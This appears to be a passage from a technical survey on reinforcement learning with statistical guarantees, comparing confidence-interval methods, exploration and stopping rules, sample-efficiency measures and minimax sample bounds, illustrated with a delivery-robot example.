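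| Normal mixture with $m = 125$ | 0.192 | 0.048 | 0.016 |
| Beta test | 0.155 | 0.056 | 0.019 |

The normal mixture gives a narrower interval than the Beta test at 1,000 and 10,000 samples because half the tries succeed, which is the worst case that Hoeffding's inequality assumes. The Beta interval narrows as the observed frequency approaches 0 or 1, while the mixture interval keeps the same width.

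### Testing the value instead of the probabilities

If an action has $K$ successors, giving each probability its own interval splits the error budget $K$ ways and allows combinations of errors that are very unlikely to occur together. The solver requires only a lower bound on the Bellman backup, which is the average $\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')V(s')$ of the successors' current values.

The value test of Kueffner and colleagues bounds this average directly. A single gambler bets against a whole distribution $Q$ over the successors. If $z_i$ is the $i$-th observed successor and $U_{i-1}$ is the distribution predicted from the first $i-1$ observations, the gambler's wealth is

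$$M_n(Q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{U_{i-1}(z_i)}{Q(z_i)}.$$

The agent keeps every $Q$ for which the wealth is at most 1/α. As before, an error occurs only if the agent discards the true distribution, so the argument needs no union bound over successors. The resulting lower bound holds for every value function at every sample size, so it remains valid as the solver's values change from one iteration to the next.

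To find the lower bound, the solver has to minimise the average value over a convex set of distributions with $K$ dimensions. Kueffner and colleagues reduce this to a search for a single number η. If the agent has observed each successor $s'$ a positive number of times $k_{s'}$, and the values are not all equal, the worst distribution has the form

$$Q_\eta(s') = \frac{k_{s'}/(\eta + V(s'))}{\sum_{r} k_{r}/(\eta + V(r))}.$$

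For very large η, this distribution is close to the observed frequencies. As η decreases, more probability moves to the low-valued successors and the gambler's wealth rises monotonically, so bisection finds the η at which the wealth is exactly 1/α.

For example, suppose an action led 60 times to a successor with value 1, 20 times to one with value 0.5, and 20 times to one with value 0. The observed average is 0.7. If the gambler's predictions start with one imaginary observation of each successor and α = 0.05, the search ends at η ≈ 0.68. The worst distribution is about (0.435, 0.207, 0.358), so the guaranteed average is 0.539. Three separate Beta tests that share the same α guarantee 0.530, which is only slightly lower.

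The gain can be larger with more successors. Suppose an action has ten successors, each observed 100 times in 1,000 tries, and α = 0.01. If five lead to certain success and five to certain failure, the value test guarantees a success probability of 0.39, compared with 0.31 for ten separate Beta tests. If only one of the ten leads to failure, the separate tests guarantee 0.85, compared with 0.82 for the value test. In that case a single probability determines the value, but the gambler in the value test still has to learn the whole distribution and loses money on poor predictions while learning it. The value test therefore suits actions with many successors whose values are mixed.

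### Dividing the budget over pairs first

The older methods first divide the error budget δ among the rounds of inference, then divide each round's share among the state-action pairs. Kueffner and colleagues divide δ among the pairs first. Each pair gets a fixed share and its own confidence sequence, which advances only when the agent samples that pair.

If the agent assigns shares of the failure probability by counting each state-action pair's own samples, a rarely visited pair's interval no longer widens at updates that brought it no data. Suppose one run in a hundred reaches a certain action, the agent updates after every run, and the k-th share is proportional to 1/k². After 10,000 runs, the agent has about 100 samples of the action. If it counts runs, it uses the 10,000th share, and the Hoeffding half-width is 0.34. If it counts the action's own samples, it uses the 100th share, and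 the half-width is 0.26.

The new order also removes the need for separate phases. With probability at least 1 − δ, every pair's set contains the true probabilities at every sample size, so a Bellman update is sound whenever the solver makes it. The agent can take a step, update the counts, recompute the state's bounds and use them to choose its next action. In the older scheme, an agent that recomputed this often would use up its budget, so it had to keep exploring with outdated bounds until the next round.

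Random visit counts are harmless as well, because each pair's confidence sequence is valid wherever the agent stops sampling that pair.

### How many samples the methods need

Kueffner and colleagues first compared the methods on single distributions with 2, 5, 10 or 50 successors and four shapes. For each type, they generated 20 distributions and 40 sets of successor values and drew 100,000 samples. Their benchmark was a Clopper–Pearson interval that uses the whole error budget at one sample size. The value test was always among the best methods and was sometimes more precise than the benchmark, which has to estimate the individual probabilities.

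They then tested 20 methods on complete learning tasks. They list 15 models, with between 62 and about 345,000 states. Each method sampled until its upper and lower bounds on the optimal value were close enough. Each run had a limit of 120 seconds, and the researchers averaged ten runs. If a method ran out of time, they counted it as needing twice as many samples as the worst method on that model. For each model, they divided each method's sample count by that of the best method. A method's score is the geometric mean of these ratios, so a score of 1 would mean that it was the best on every model.

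The three tests had the lowest scores: 1.3 for the value test, and 1.5 for both the Beta test and the version that predicts with the running average. The 2019 method of Ashok and colleagues scored 50. This was a new implementation with the error in the code corrected and the improvements by Meggendorfer and colleagues added. The other scores were:

| Interval | Rounds, halving | Rounds, squared | Per pair, halving | Per pair, squared | Stitched | Betting |
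|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 22 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 11 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 23 | 8.6 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 19 | 5.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 | – | – |

In the "rounds" columns, the agent first divides the budget over time, using batches that either double in size each round or grow with the square of the round number. In the "per pair" columns, it first divides the budget over state-action pairs. It then uses up each pair's share in one of two ways: in amounts that halve at each update, with updates increasingly far apart, or at every sample, in amounts that shrink with the square of the sample count.

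The paper's headline 50-fold reduction in samples compares the 2019 method with whichever method was best on each model. The value test alone reduces samples about 38-fold (50/1.3 ≈ 38).

The schedule accounts for most of this. The method that scored 22 uses nearly the same statistics as the 2019 method but much smaller batches. With Hoeffding intervals throughout, squared rounds lower the score to 6.8, and dividing the budget over pairs first lowers it to 3.3. Replacing those intervals with the value test lowers it by only a further factor of 2.5. Kueffner and colleagues conjecture that up-to-date bounds help the agent explore the right parts of the model, but the experiment does not separate this effect from that of narrower intervals.

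The 2019 method's score also depends on how it was reimplemented. Ashok and colleagues left the batch size open. The original experiments used 10,000 runs per batch, while the new implementation doubles the batch size each time.

There is little evidence for the value test's particular advantage, because 13 of the 15 models have at most 1.5 successors per action on average. The other two, evade-mdp and random-grid, average 2.9 and 2.7. On evade-mdp, the value test needed about 317,000 samples and the Beta test about 1.35 million. On random-grid, the value test timed out. On a network protocol whose actions nearly all have one successor, the Beta test needed slightly fewer samples than the value test.

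Some tasks were also very easy. Two of the wireless network models required the upper and lower bounds to be only within 0.7 and 0.9 of each other, which barely narrows down the value. Every task required both bounds, so the ranking might be different for a user who only needs to certify that the value is above some threshold.

The researchers paid little attention to running time because they judged that collecting real samples usually takes far more resources than analysing them. Every method handled thousands of updates per second. The value test was sometimes numerically unstable, and the Clopper–Pearson routine had trouble with large counts and very small error probabilities. In such cases the implementation rounds conservatively, which keeps the bounds correct but makes them wider.

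### Choosing a method

An agent that computes only one certificate, from sample sizes fixed in advance, needs none of these repairs, and Clopper–Pearson intervals are its best choice. They also work well for a few updates at widely spaced sample sizes. With updates at 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 samples and halving shares, the half-width at 1,000 samples is about 0.047 when half the tries succeed, which is narrower than the Beta test's. This repair is the easiest to add to existing software, and its score of 1.6 is close to the best.

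For updates after every sample, the Beta test is a good default when most actions have one or two successors. It needs only the counts and a short bisection. A user with a rough idea of the probabilities can replace the imaginary success and failure with a better starting guess. A poor guess widens the interval but does not make it invalid.

The value test is worth its extra computation when samples are hard to obtain and actions have many successors with mixed values. When samples are easy to obtain and speed matters more, Kueffner and colleagues recommend the betting version of the empirical Bernstein interval, which has a closed formula. The betting version of the Hoeffding interval is a poor substitute, with a score of 11.

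Some statistical software offers asymptotic confidence sequences, which *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes as the time-uniform counterpart of intervals based on the central limit theorem. Their guarantee is only approximate at any finite sample size, so they cannot support a PAC certificate.

The agent has to choose its method, along with settings such as $m$ or the update schedule, before it sees the data. If it computes several kinds of interval and reports the narrowest, it again favors intervals that are narrow by chance, and the error probability can exceed α unless the agent divides α among them.

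## Choosing which trajectories to collect and when to stop

How much an agent can choose its data depends on its access to the environment. With a good simulator, it may be able to sample any action in any state. At the other extreme, it has only a fixed record of past transitions and can't collect more. The learning loop lies between these extremes, because every run begins in the start state and the agent controls its data only through its actions. If only one run in a hundred reaches a certain state, the agent learns about that state slowly.

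### Exploring with the best case and reporting the worst case

If the delivery robot explored with its robust policy, it would drive only route B. Route A's interval would stay at [0.43, 1], and the robot would keep choosing B no matter how many runs it made.

An optimistic explorer drives A instead, because A's best case is higher. If A succeeds in 900 of its first 1,000 tries, its Hoeffding interval is about [0.85, 0.95], and the robust policy switches to A with a certificate of 0.85. The Beta test, which is valid at every sample size, gives [0.86, 0.93] for the same data. The robust policy would actually switch much earlier, because 45 successes in 50 tries put A's lower bound at 0.69.

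If A had turned out to be poor, the same runs would have pulled its upper end below B's, and the explorer would have gone back to B. Either way, the runs answer the question of whether A is better. The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) give a general version of this argument for runs of fixed length. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the optimistic policy, $\tilde P$ the best-case transition function, and $\tilde V(s)$ the resulting optimistic value of state $s$. If the uncertainty set contains the true transition function $P^\circ$ and every run ends, then

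$$V^{*} - V^{\tilde\pi}_{P^\circ} \;\le\; U - V^{\tilde\pi}_{P^\circ} \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \sum_{s'} \big(\tilde P - P^\circ\big)(s_t,a_t,s')\,\tilde V(s')\Big],$$

where the expectation is over runs of $\tilde\pi$ in the real environment. The left side is how far the exploring policy falls short of the optimum. The right side adds up the errors in the optimistic model at the states and actions that this policy itself visits. If the policy is far from optimal, its own runs must therefore pass through transitions that the agent has badly overestimated, and those runs supply the data to correct them.

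Choosing trajectories optimistically helps find the best policy, but it is not always the quickest way to raise the certificate. Suppose the robot has 20 runs left and both routes keep succeeding at their observed rates. Using all 20 on B raises the certificate from 0.67 to 0.68, while using them on A leaves it at 0.67. With 100 runs left, the certificate would reach 0.72 using B and 0.76 using A.

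### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers the policy that the agent returns, not the one it uses to explore. While the robot reports 0.67 for route B, it is driving route A, for which it can guarantee only 0.43. Kueffner and colleagues state that their method deliberately explores unsafe states. This is harmless in a simulator but may be unacceptable on a real road.

Some robust learning methods avoid the problem by collecting data with the robust policy, but Suilen and colleagues note that this can slow the search for an optimal policy. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) offers a compromise in which the learner must never do significantly worse than a baseline policy. The learner uses the optimistic estimate to select a policy and the pessimistic estimate to check it against the baseline. For example, if the robot's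 worst-case average success rate must stay above 0.60, it could drive A on up to 29% of its runs and B on the rest, because 0.29 × 0.43 + 0.71 × 0.67 ≈ 0.60.

### Uniform, optimistic and goal-guided sampling

The simplest alternative to optimism is to pick actions uniformly at random. Its drawback is clear in a bandit problem, which has a single state and many actions, called arms. One benchmark used by Suilen and colleagues has 99 arms with success probabilities 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.99. After 10,000 runs of uniform sampling, each arm has been tried about 101 times. With δ = 0.01, one Hoeffding interval per arm, and observed rates equal to the true ones, this is enough to certify a success probability of at least 0.77 for the best arm.

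An optimistic explorer that compares the upper ends of the intervals before capping them at 1 keeps those ends roughly level across arms. By the same point, it has tried the best arm about 1,800 times and an arm with success rate 0.50 only about 17 times, and it can certify a success rate of 0.94. Using intervals that remain valid when visit counts are random would lower both certificates.

Uniform sampling does even worse when success takes many steps. Another benchmark is a chain of 30 states with three actions, which move the agent forward with probability 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05 and otherwise send it back to the start. Reaching the end takes 29 forward moves in a row. If each move succeeds with probability $q$, the expected number of steps is $(q^{-29}-1)/(1-q)$. This is about 69 for the best policy, which has $q = 0.95$. Choosing actions uniformly at random gives $q = 0.5$ and takes about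 a billion steps, so a uniform explorer learns almost nothing about the far end of the chain.

Goal-guided sampling also uses the objective to decide when to end a run. Suilen and colleagues restart a run when the graph shows that the agent will certainly reach the target or can no longer reach it. Kueffner and colleagues choose the action with the highest current value in each state until the run reaches the goal or a sink, a state from which the goal is unreachable.

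The agent can then ignore whole regions of the model. Suppose a third route leads to an unexplored industrial estate with probability at most 0.3 and otherwise fails. Even if the estate guaranteed delivery, this route would succeed with probability at most 0.3, below the 0.67 that B already guarantees, so the agent never needs to explore the estate. For models with known probabilities, Brázdil and colleagues use the same principle to construct only the states that sampled paths visit. For some models, they report tight bounds after building a small fraction of the state space.

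Optimistic exploration can get stuck in loops. The "wait" action has the same optimistic value as the best route, so an explorer that breaks the tie by waiting collects no useful data. Kueffner and colleagues remove such loops beforehand by merging end components, while Suilen and colleagues limit the length of each run. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) studies goals written in linear temporal logic, a language for conditions on whole runs. Its algorithm computes an optimistic policy for each episode and follows it until a set deadline.

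Uniform sampling is still reasonable if the user hasn't settled on a goal, because data collected for one goal may contain little information about the transitions that matter for another.

### Re-solving when a count doubles

After new data arrive, the agent can compute a new exploring policy and a new robust policy, but doing so after every run is expensive. Suilen and colleagues use a doubling schedule:

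1. For each state-action pair, keep an old count of the visits already used in the model and a new count of the visits since the last update.
2. Before each run, check whether any pair's new count has reached its old count.
3. If so, update the intervals, compute both policies, add the new counts to the old ones and reset the new counts to zero.
4. Collect the next run with the current exploring policy.

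As printed, their algorithm also updates whenever some pair has never been visited, because both of its counts are zero. A pair that no run ever reaches would then cause an update before every run. Requiring the new count to be at least 1, as well as at least the old count, would avoid this.

With this change, the number of updates has a simple bound. The first update that a pair triggers leaves it with an old count of at least 1, and every later one at least doubles that count. A pair with $N$ visits can therefore trigger at most $1 + \log_2 N$ updates. For $D$ pairs and $T$ steps in total, with $T$ at least $2D$, the number of updates after the initial solution is at most

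$$D\left(1 + \log_2 \frac{T}{D}\right).$$

The robot's two routes need at most 39 updates in a million runs. The chain has 87 pairs outside its final state, so it needs at most 1,260 updates in a million steps.

The agent loses little precision by waiting to update the model. Excluding visits in the latest run, the model always contains more than half of the data for each visited state-action pair, so a Hoeffding interval is at most $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ times as wide as it would be with all the data. The schedule saves computation but does not keep the certificate valid under repeated looks at the data.

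### Three ways to stop

An agent can stop after a fixed number of runs, when the certificate $\hat v$ reaches a required threshold, or when the gap between the upper bound $U$ and $\hat v$ is small enough. The figures below again use Hoeffding half-widths for the robot and assume observed rates of 0.90 for A and 0.80 for B.

| Rule | Total tries needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 100 tries for each route | 100 on A, 100 on B | A succeeds at least 0.75 of the time |
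| Certificate of at least 0.75 | 98 on A | A is good enough |
| Gap of at most 0.05 | about 3,500 on A, 140 on B | A is within 0.05 of the best route |

A budget is easy to plan, but the final certificate may be too low to be useful. A threshold suits a user with a definite requirement who doesn't care whether a better policy exists. If no policy can meet the requirement, sampling could continue forever, so the agent should also stop when $U$ falls below the threshold. If a customer demanded 0.95, the robot could report after about 880 tries of A and 100 of B that neither route is good enough.

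The gap rule needs the most trajectories of the three here because it has to bound the value of the best route from both above and below. The gap limits how far the policy can fall short of the maximum, although one can't tell exactly whether the maximum has been reached. Suilen and colleagues give that uncertainty as their reason for having the user stop the process manually when the task is to maximise a value.

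The threshold and gap rules depend on the data, so their intervals must be valid at every update. Using such intervals would change the numbers of tries in the table.

### The 2022 experiments

Suilen and colleagues tested their loop on six problems:

| Problem | Size | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 30 states | Reach the last state in as few steps as possible |
| Slippery grid | 100 states | Reach a corner without entering a trap; moves go the intended way with probability 0.55 |
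| Aircraft | a small model | Pass another aircraft without colliding; manoeuvres succeed with probability 0.8 |
| Bandit | 99 arms | Maximise the probability of success |
| Betting, favourable | 300 states | Maximise coins after six bets, each won with probability 0.8 |
| Betting, unfavourable | 300 states | The same, with each bet won with probability 0.2 |

The researchers compared four ways of building a model from the counts. The first uses linearly updating intervals, described below. The second uses Hoeffding intervals, which they call PAC intervals, with a total error probability of 0.01. The third, MAP estimation, combines the counts with a prior to get a single estimate for each probability. The fourth is a modified version of UCRL2 that still explores optimistically but reports a robust policy instead of an optimistic one. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

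The experiments measured how well each reported policy performed in the true environment and how far its predicted value was from that performance. A prediction above the true performance counts as a failure, because the user would expect more than the policy delivers.

In every problem, linearly updating intervals were the first to produce an optimal policy, although Hoeffding intervals did about as well on the chain and the grid. Linearly updating intervals also had the smallest prediction errors in the betting games and the bandit. The predictions of the three interval methods were usually too low, while those of MAP estimation were often too high. In the unfavourable betting game, bad estimates also led MAP estimation to a suboptimal policy, and it took almost 10,000 trajectories to recover. The interval methods avoided this mistake because the worst-case policy is not to bet, which is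 optimal when the chance of winning is 0.2.

On the chain, all three interval methods temporarily led to wrong actions, probably because of bad estimates for states near the end. With linearly updating and Hoeffding intervals, this happened after about 5 trajectories, and they had recovered by about 100. With the modified UCRL2, it happened after about 1,000 trajectories, and the method recovered only after about 100,000.

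Suilen and colleagues attribute UCRL2's slowness to its being a reinforcement learning algorithm that favours broader exploration. The width of its intervals is a more direct explanation. The modified version uses the radius of the original algorithm's L1 ball as the half-width for every single probability:

$$\sqrt{\frac{14\,|S|\,\ln(2|A|t/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $t$ is the number of steps so far. On the chain, with $t$ = 100,000, this half-width stays above 1 until a pair has about 7,500 samples, so until then the intervals exclude almost nothing. The Hoeffding half-width drops below 1 after six samples. For the same width, the modified UCRL2 needs about 1,400 times as many samples. Making Hoeffding intervals valid at up to 100,000 sample sizes with a union bound would account for only a factor of about 2. The result is therefore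 weak evidence about how UCRL2 explores.

Suilen and colleagues centre the Hoeffding intervals in the experiments on the MAP estimate, which the prior pulls towards equal probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency, so the stated guarantee does not strictly cover these intervals. After 95 successes in 100 tries, for example, the observed frequency is 0.95 but the centre is about 0.88. On the chain, the shift is small compared with the half-width of 0.23.

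### Linearly updating intervals

The method with the best results treats the current interval as if it came from an earlier batch of data. Each transition has an interval $[\ell, u]$ and a strength between $\underline n$ and $\overline n$, which is the number of imaginary observations behind the interval. After $N$ new tries of the action, $k$ of which led to the successor, the new interval is

$$\ell' = \frac{n\,\ell + k}{n + N}, \qquad u' = \frac{n\,u + k}{n + N}.$$

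The update uses the larger strength $n = \overline n$ if the new data agree with the current intervals. The data conflict with the lower ends if any successor of the action appeared less often than its interval allows, and with the upper ends if any appeared more often. The update then uses the smaller strength $n = \underline n$ for the ends in conflict, which gives the new data more weight. Both strengths increase by $N$ after the update.

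The experiments start with the interval [0.0001, 0.9999] and strengths of 5 and 10. Suppose route A succeeds in 9 of 10 tries. The data agree with the interval, so

$$\ell' = \frac{10 \times 0.0001 + 9}{20} \approx 0.45, \qquad u' = \frac{10 \times 0.9999 + 9}{20} \approx 0.95.$$

The strengths become 15 and 20. If only 2 of the next ten tries succeed, the observed rate of 0.2 conflicts with the interval [0.45, 0.95], so the update uses strength 15 and gives [0.35, 0.65]. Suilen and colleagues say that an interval may widen again after a conflict, but by their formula this can happen only if the action has at least three successors. With two successors, a conflict affects both ends equally, so the interval moves but still narrows.

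These intervals carry no PAC guarantee, because their width doesn't reflect how much the observed frequency varies by chance. Under agreement, the width shrinks roughly as $1/n$, where $n$ is now the number of samples, while the random error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. If the agent processes 1,000 tries of route A in one batch and observes 900 successes, it gets [0.891, 0.901]. When the true rate is 0.90, an interval built this way contains it only about a third of the time. The lower end, which serves as the certificate, exceeds the true rate nearly one time in five.

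Even so, the average certificate in this example is 0.891, which is below 0.90. An average prediction error over 100 repetitions can therefore look conservative even when many individual certificates are false. False certificates are less likely in models with many uncertain transitions, because the robust calculation sets all of those transitions to their worst values at once.

*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) also uses the method. It acknowledges that the learned model may not contain the true one, but says experiments have shown that the intervals are tighter and still sound. Its version has a single strength, initially 0, so both ends of the interval equal $k/N$ after the first update.

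### When the environment changes during learning

Suilen and colleagues designed linearly updating intervals partly for environments that change. They cap the strengths to limit how much old data can outweigh new data. Suppose an action's success rate has dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 and the agent updates after every ten tries. With the strength capped at 100, an estimate of 0.95 falls to about 0.40 after 100 new tries. With an uncapped strength of 10,000, it would still be 0.94.

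An optimistic explorer might never notice that an action it has abandoned has become better. In the experiment, the agent therefore follows the optimistic policy with probability 0.8 and otherwise picks one of the other actions at random. This makes exploration much slower on the chain, where a run takes 69 steps on average with the best policy but about 2,000 with this much randomness.

The researchers swapped the chain's transition probabilities after 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 trajectories, so that the best action became the worst. They tried three caps and similarly limited the priors of MAP estimation and UCRL2. Only linearly updating intervals produced optimal policies both before and after the change, and they adapted faster with lower caps.

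This test does not include Hoeffding intervals because Hoeffding's inequality assumes all samples come from one fixed distribution. If an action succeeded in 950 of 1,000 tries before the change and 50 of 1,000 after it, the pooled frequency is 0.50. More data would narrow the interval around this average, although the current success rate is 0.05.

Gradually forgetting old data lets the agent adapt, but it also has a drawback. For an action with two successors, the centre of a capped interval keeps fluctuating even as the interval narrows with every update. With a cap of 100, updates after every ten tries and a true rate of 0.90, the centre typically varies by about 0.02, however narrow the interval becomes. The doubling schedule can also delay the agent's response to a change. If every pair has 10,000 visits when the environment changes, the agent takes at least 10,000 more steps before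 it updates any policy.

No method covered here combines this kind of adaptation with a PAC certificate. Kueffner and colleagues list transition probabilities that change over time as future work for their confidence sequences.

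## Measuring sample efficiency

A sample-efficient learner gets a good result from little data, but researchers define a good result differently. Kueffner and colleagues aim to use few samples but deliberately leave that aim undefined, because even for a single distribution the best method depends on the true probabilities.

### Six measures

Theorists usually study learning in episodes, which are runs of a fixed length $H$, called the horizon. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy the agent follows in episode $k$, and let $\Delta_k = V^* - V^{\pi_k}_{P^\circ}$ be the amount by which that policy's value falls short of the optimum.

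| Measure | Quantity | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Certified value | $\hat v$ after a given number of trajectories | Finding a good policy and proving that it is good |
| Samples to a given gap | Samples until $U - \hat v \le \varepsilon$ | Pinning down the optimal value from both sides |
| Best-policy identification | Episodes until the agent stops and returns a policy that is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ | Telling good policies from bad ones |
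| PAC-MDP | $N_\varepsilon$, the number of episodes with $\Delta_k > \varepsilon$ | Seldom following a bad policy |
| Uniform-PAC | $N_\varepsilon$ for every ε at once | Improving without end |
| Regret | $\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_T$ after $T$ episodes | Losing little reward while learning |

PAC-MDP, uniform-PAC and regret depend on the policies the agent follows while it learns, so exploration counts against the agent. With the other measures, only what the agent outputs at the end matters.

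Suppose two delivery robots start afresh and each make 10,000 runs. One drives only route A, which succeeds with probability 0.90. The other alternates between A and route B, which succeeds with probability 0.80. With Hoeffding intervals, an error probability of 0.025 per route and observed rates equal to the true ones, the results are:

| Measure | Only A | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| Certified value | 0.885 | 0.879 |
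| Gap $U - \hat v$ | 0.115 | 0.042 |
| Runs with a policy more than 0.05 below optimal | 0 | 5,000 |
| Regret | 0 | 500 |

The robot that drives only A does better on certified value, mistakes and regret, but the alternating robot does better on the gap because it has evidence that B is no better. The first robot was also lucky to choose A. If A had been the worse route, it would have lost 0.10 on every run forever, which is why theorists ask for guarantees that hold in every environment.

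Best-policy identification is also easier than closing the gap. For ε = 0.05, the alternating robot needs about 7,000 runs before $U - \hat v$ is small enough, since it must know A's success rate to within 0.025 either way. After about 780 runs, it can already rule out that B is more than 0.05 better than A. It can then return A without knowing A's value precisely. (Intervals that stay valid at every update would raise both numbers.)

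### Mistakes, regret and uniform-PAC

PAC-MDP and regret can rank the same two learners differently. Suppose the best route, A, succeeds with probability 0.9, route C with probability 0.88, and route D never. Over 10,000 runs, a robot that always takes C has a regret of 200, while one that takes D 100 times and then switches to A has a regret of 90. PAC-MDP counts a run as a mistake if the robot's policy is more than ε worse than the best one. If ε = 0.05, the first robot makes no mistakes and the second makes 100. If ε = 0.01, the first makes 10,000 and the second still makes 100.

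Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, describe the weaknesses of both measures. A PAC-MDP guarantee holds for one ε and allows a learner to stay ε/2 below the optimum in every episode. Many algorithms with this guarantee stop improving once they are within ε of the optimum. Regret does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. In drug treatment, these might be rare serious complications and frequent minor side effects. An algorithm with the best possible regret bound may still make severe mistakes infinitely often, if they become rare enough.

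No algorithm can fully satisfy both measures. For its expected average loss per episode to shrink towards zero in every environment, a learner must keep trying each action forever, because a finite number of tries always leaves some chance that a rejected action is the best one. If an action is bad, each of those tries is a mistake. A PAC-MDP learner can stop trying an action that seems bad and accept a probability δ of being wrong.

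Uniform-PAC resolves most of this conflict. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, $N_\varepsilon$ stays below a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ (and in the size of the problem and $\log(1/\delta)$) for all ε simultaneously. The agent then converges to optimal behaviour, and its regret is also small with high probability. To see why, suppose $N_\varepsilon \le C/\varepsilon^2$ for every ε. An episode with gap $\Delta_k$ counts as a mistake for every ε below $\Delta_k$, so integrating the number of mistakes over ε gives the regret:

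$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\Delta_k \;\le\; \int_0^\infty \min\!\Big(T,\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)\,d\varepsilon \;=\; 2\sqrt{CT}.$$

A guarantee for one ε yields only a regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

The algorithm in Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill is uniform-PAC. It uses confidence intervals that shrink like $\sqrt{\ln\ln n/n}$ and hold at every sample size $n$. Intervals of this kind also keep a certificate valid at every update. Older regret algorithms use widths proportional to $\sqrt{\ln T/n}$, where $T$ is the number of episodes so far. These widths grow while the agent does not take an action, so it eventually tries every action again.

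A regret bound can also yield a near-optimal policy. If an agent picks one of its $K$ past policies at random before each new run, its expected gap to the optimum is the average of those policies' gaps, which is the regret divided by $K$. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, point out that a good final policy does not imply low regret, since losses during learning may have been large.

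### Policy certificates

Unlike these bounds, the return and optimality certificates of Dann and colleagues indicate how well the next episode will go on average. Before episode $k$, the agent reports an interval for its policy's expected return and an upper bound $\varepsilon_k$ on $\Delta_k$. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reports are correct in every episode. An agent could meet this condition by always reporting the widest possible interval, so the definition also limits either the number of episodes with $\varepsilon_k > \varepsilon$ or the sum of all the $\varepsilon_k$.

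Their algorithm for finite MDPs, ORLC, works backwards from the last step of the episode:

1. It computes an upper bound on the optimal value of each action from the observed frequencies plus a margin for error.
2. It selects the action with the highest upper bound, which makes the policy optimistic.
3. It computes a lower bound on the value of that same policy.
4. It reports the two bounds at the start state as the return interval, and their difference as $\varepsilon_k$.

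A robust lower bound, like the one Schnitzer and colleagues prove, corresponds only to the lower end of a policy certificate's return interval. It also covers the policy the agent would deploy, so someone deciding what to deploy needs this bound. Someone deciding whether to allow the next exploratory run needs a policy certificate, which covers the policy the agent is about to follow. For the optimistic robot about to try route A, the certificate is [0.43, 1] with $\varepsilon_k$ = 0.57. Steier suggests using policy certificates for deployment too, by releasing the current policy only once $\varepsilon_k$ is below a tolerance.

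A worst-case model drawn from an L1 ball that contains the true distribution gives a lower bound that is valid for every policy at once, but this adds a factor of $\sqrt S$ to the margin, where $S$ is the number of states. ORLC instead needs accuracy only for the optimal value function, which does not depend on the data. It then uses the upper and lower bounds it has already computed to correct for the difference between that function and the value of its own policy. This removes $\sqrt S$ from the leading term of the margin but adds a term of $45SH^2\phi^2$, where $\phi^2$ shrinks roughly as $1/n$ with the number of visits. With 1,000 states, four actions, a horizon $H$ of 50 and δ = 0.05, this term alone exceeds the maximum return until a state-action pair has about 30 million visits. Dann and colleagues give a version with tighter intervals in their appendix, which is a better starting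 point for usable certificates.

They tested a related algorithm on a simulated problem with 10 states, 40 actions and a horizon of 5, in which the rewards depend on background information such as a customer's profile. When they changed the mix of profiles halfway through 4 million episodes, both the policy's true shortfall and the certificates jumped. Over the whole experiment, the two had a correlation of 0.94. This makes the certificates useful for detecting when a policy gets worse, but a high correlation does not mean that the bounds were close to the true shortfall.

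### The minimax rate

A minimax rate describes how many samples the best possible algorithm needs in the hardest environment of a given size. For finite-horizon problems with $S$ states and $A$ actions, Steier gives it as

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{episodes},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The formula assumes a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, so the maximum return is $H$, and it measures ε on that scale. It also allows the transition probabilities to differ from one step of the episode to the next. If they stay the same, as in most of the work on robust learning loops, $H^2$ replaces $H^3$.

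*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) proves the lower bound. In its hard environment, the agent waits in the start state for up to a fixed number of steps, then walks down a tree to a leaf and chooses an action. Every choice leads to a rewarding state with probability 1/2, except for one combination of time, leaf and action that has a slightly higher probability. There are about $HSA$ combinations, and each episode tests one. Since the rewarding state gives reward for a number of steps proportional to $H$, a difference of $\varepsilon$ in return corresponds to a difference of about $\varepsilon/H$ in probability. Detecting it takes about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ tries per combination, which gives $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ in total. The example shows that one factor of $H$ comes from having separate probabilities to learn at each step. Steier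 attributes this factor to a union bound over the steps, but a union bound adds only a logarithmic factor.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that an algorithm achieves this rate for every ε up to $H$. Earlier algorithms achieved it only after collecting a minimum amount of data, called the burn-in, which could be very large.

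Suppose there are 1,000 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 50, and the user accepts an error of 10% of the maximum return, so ε = 5. Then

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 4 \times 50^3}{5^2} = 20\ \text{million episodes},$$

or a billion transitions. With the same probabilities at every step, the figure is 400,000 episodes, or 20 million transitions. Both work out at 5,000 samples for each distribution that the agent has to learn.

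These figures show how the requirement grows, not how many episodes a real algorithm needs. The full bounds contain further terms, which dominate at this size. The table sets unstated constants to 1 and leaves out logarithms except where shown:

| Probabilities | Bound | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| May change at each step | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 2 × 10⁷ |
| May change at each step | The same, times the proven factor $\log^5(SAHK/\delta)$, with δ = 0.05 | 7 × 10¹⁵ |
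| Fixed | $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 × 10⁵ |
| Fixed | $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2 + S^2AH^3/\varepsilon$ | 10¹¹ |
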